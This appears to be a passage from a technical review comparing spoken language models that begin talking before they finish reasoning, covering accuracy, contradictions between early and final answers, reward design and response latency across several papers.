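The results for *Mind-Paced Speaking* fit this explanation. On word problems, the model was as accurate when it began speaking immediately as when it reasoned for 80 tokens first. On arithmetic with long numbers, its accuracy was 71.7% when it began speaking immediately, 84.9% when it reasoned for 80 tokens first, and 88.4% when it finished reasoning before speaking. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of immediate speech to the opening words, which the model produces without reasoning. On the harder English part of URO-Bench, which tests conversation more broadly, the model scored 74.8 when it began speaking immediately and 85.0 when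 it reasoned first.

In one of their examples, Robin's hair is 16 inches long, he cuts off 11 inches, and it grows by 12. The spoken response includes the step that 16 minus 11 is 5. Two steps later, the model checks the question to confirm that subtracting was right. It was, but if it had been wrong, the user would have heard the mistake before the check.

The speaking copy might also have trouble correcting such a mistake. In its input, all the reasoning produced so far comes before the words already spoken, as though the reasoning had been done first, so a wrong opening would appear after reasoning that contradicts it. The training described in the paper pairs incomplete reasoning with a good answer, which gives the model little practice at recovering from a bad one.

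Progress remarks can cause the same problem if they announce a result. "The morning flight looks cheaper" may turn out to be wrong, while "I'm comparing the two fares" carries little risk of that. In *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud*, the thinker receives the remarks before it writes the final answer, and the training answers were rewritten to be consistent with them. This should make the reply more coherent, but it could also make the thinker more likely to repeat an early mistake instead of correcting it.

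ReVerT sometimes loses or changes the answer when it rephrases what the reasoning model writes. In tests by Woo and colleagues on SciBench, a set of university science problems, accuracy fell from 50.7% to 47.3% with ReVerT, and to 42.1% with its smallest version. The version that waited for all the reasoning scored 47.4%, which suggests that speaking early wasn't the cause. These results cast doubt on their claim that ReVerT adds no safety risk because it only rephrases.

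With early speech, ReVerT could also voice part of a harmful answer that a reasoning model considers before deciding to refuse. The tests used questions with mostly orderly solutions, so they provide little evidence about reasoning that changes direction.

### Final accuracy and contradictions

Final accuracy doesn't measure how often a model speaks an answer too early. A response that begins with "48" and ends with the correct "32" may count as right. If the model sticks to a wrong opening, the response counts as wrong, but the score doesn't record why. *Mind-Paced Speaking* measures accuracy, dialogue quality and delay, but not contradictions. Woo and colleagues measure accuracy, delay and how well the answers suit speech.

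Xie and colleagues do address the problem in their training data. They wrote spoken answers that open with a neutral phrase, while the reasoning starts on the question immediately. They then joined the two in the order the model would generate them and used a GPT-based checker to remove examples in which part of the answer came before the reasoning that supports it. They don't report how often the trained model still makes this mistake.

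*STITCH* comes closer to measuring it. GPT-4o checked 1,310 answers to GSM8K questions and found that about 5% stated a result before the reasoning had calculated it. In the paper's printed example, the spoken answer correctly gives the number of fireworks as 120 before the reasoning reaches that number. The 5% therefore includes any result spoken early, whether or not it was correct, and the paper doesn't report how many of those results the later reasoning contradicted.

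Only Du and colleagues use a score that explicitly penalises contradictions. A language model rated the spoken sentences, joined together, 0 if they contradicted each other, 1 if they were correct but disjointed, and 2 if they flowed well. The average rose from 1.65 to 1.83 with better training data and the fluency reward. The paper doesn't report the share of zeros, but an average of 1.83 means at most 8.5% of answers scored 0. The rating covers only what the voice says, so it wouldn't detect an inconsistency between the spoken answer and the reasoning.

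Their accuracy reward scores only the last spoken segment, so an answer that says "48" early on and ends with the correct "32" can still get the full accuracy reward. Because GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, training could then reinforce the early mistake along with the correction. The fluency reward may discourage this, since contradictory sentences tend to be less probable, but it doesn't check for contradictions directly. A reward computed from all the spoken segments could.

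A system could still catch some errors before the user hears them. When text runs ahead of the voice, as in Mini-Omni-Reasoner, the model has written words it hasn't yet spoken. The system could compare these words with the latest reasoning and replace any that conflict. None of the four methods in the table includes such a step, and it couldn't help with the opening words.

This timing also matters for refusals. If a model decides during its reasoning whether to refuse, a version that speaks first begins its reply before it has decided. None of the four papers reports refusal rates, so it's unknown whether these models start to comply with requests they later decline.

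### When the answer arrives

A model that starts replying sooner can still reach its answer later if it speaks its reasoning aloud first. Xie and colleagues designed Mini-Omni-Reasoner partly to avoid this delay. On Spoken-MQA, it averaged 43 spoken words per reply, while the larger Qwen2.5-Omni-7B averaged 116 because it spoke its reasoning.

The token counts in *STITCH* allow a rough comparison of when each version finishes speaking, which is usually when it gives the answer to a maths problem. The estimates below assume that each version generates 80 tokens a second and speaks 3.5 text tokens a second. MultiArith is an easier set of maths problems.

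| Version | First speech, MultiArith | End of answer, MultiArith | First speech, GSM8K | End of answer, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks first | 0.5 s | 24 s | 0.5 s | 18 s |
| Reasons first | 1.7 s | 16 s | 1.7 s | 23 s |
| Finishes reasoning, then speaks | 2.7 s | 16 s | 5.0 s | 25 s |

On GSM8K, the spoken answer ends about seven seconds sooner when the model starts speaking before it finishes reasoning than when it reasons first. On MultiArith, it ends about eight seconds later, because the answers average 81 text tokens instead of 45. The paper doesn't explain why the answers are longer, and a few very long ones could have raised the average.

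People who compared the versions on 100 GSM8K questions found speaking first the most responsive. On a scale from −3 to 3, they favoured it over finishing the reasoning by 1.69 and over reasoning first by 0.85. They rated responsiveness, and only on GSM8K, where speaking first also finishes soonest, so their ratings can't show whether people would accept a quick start followed by a longer wait for the answer.
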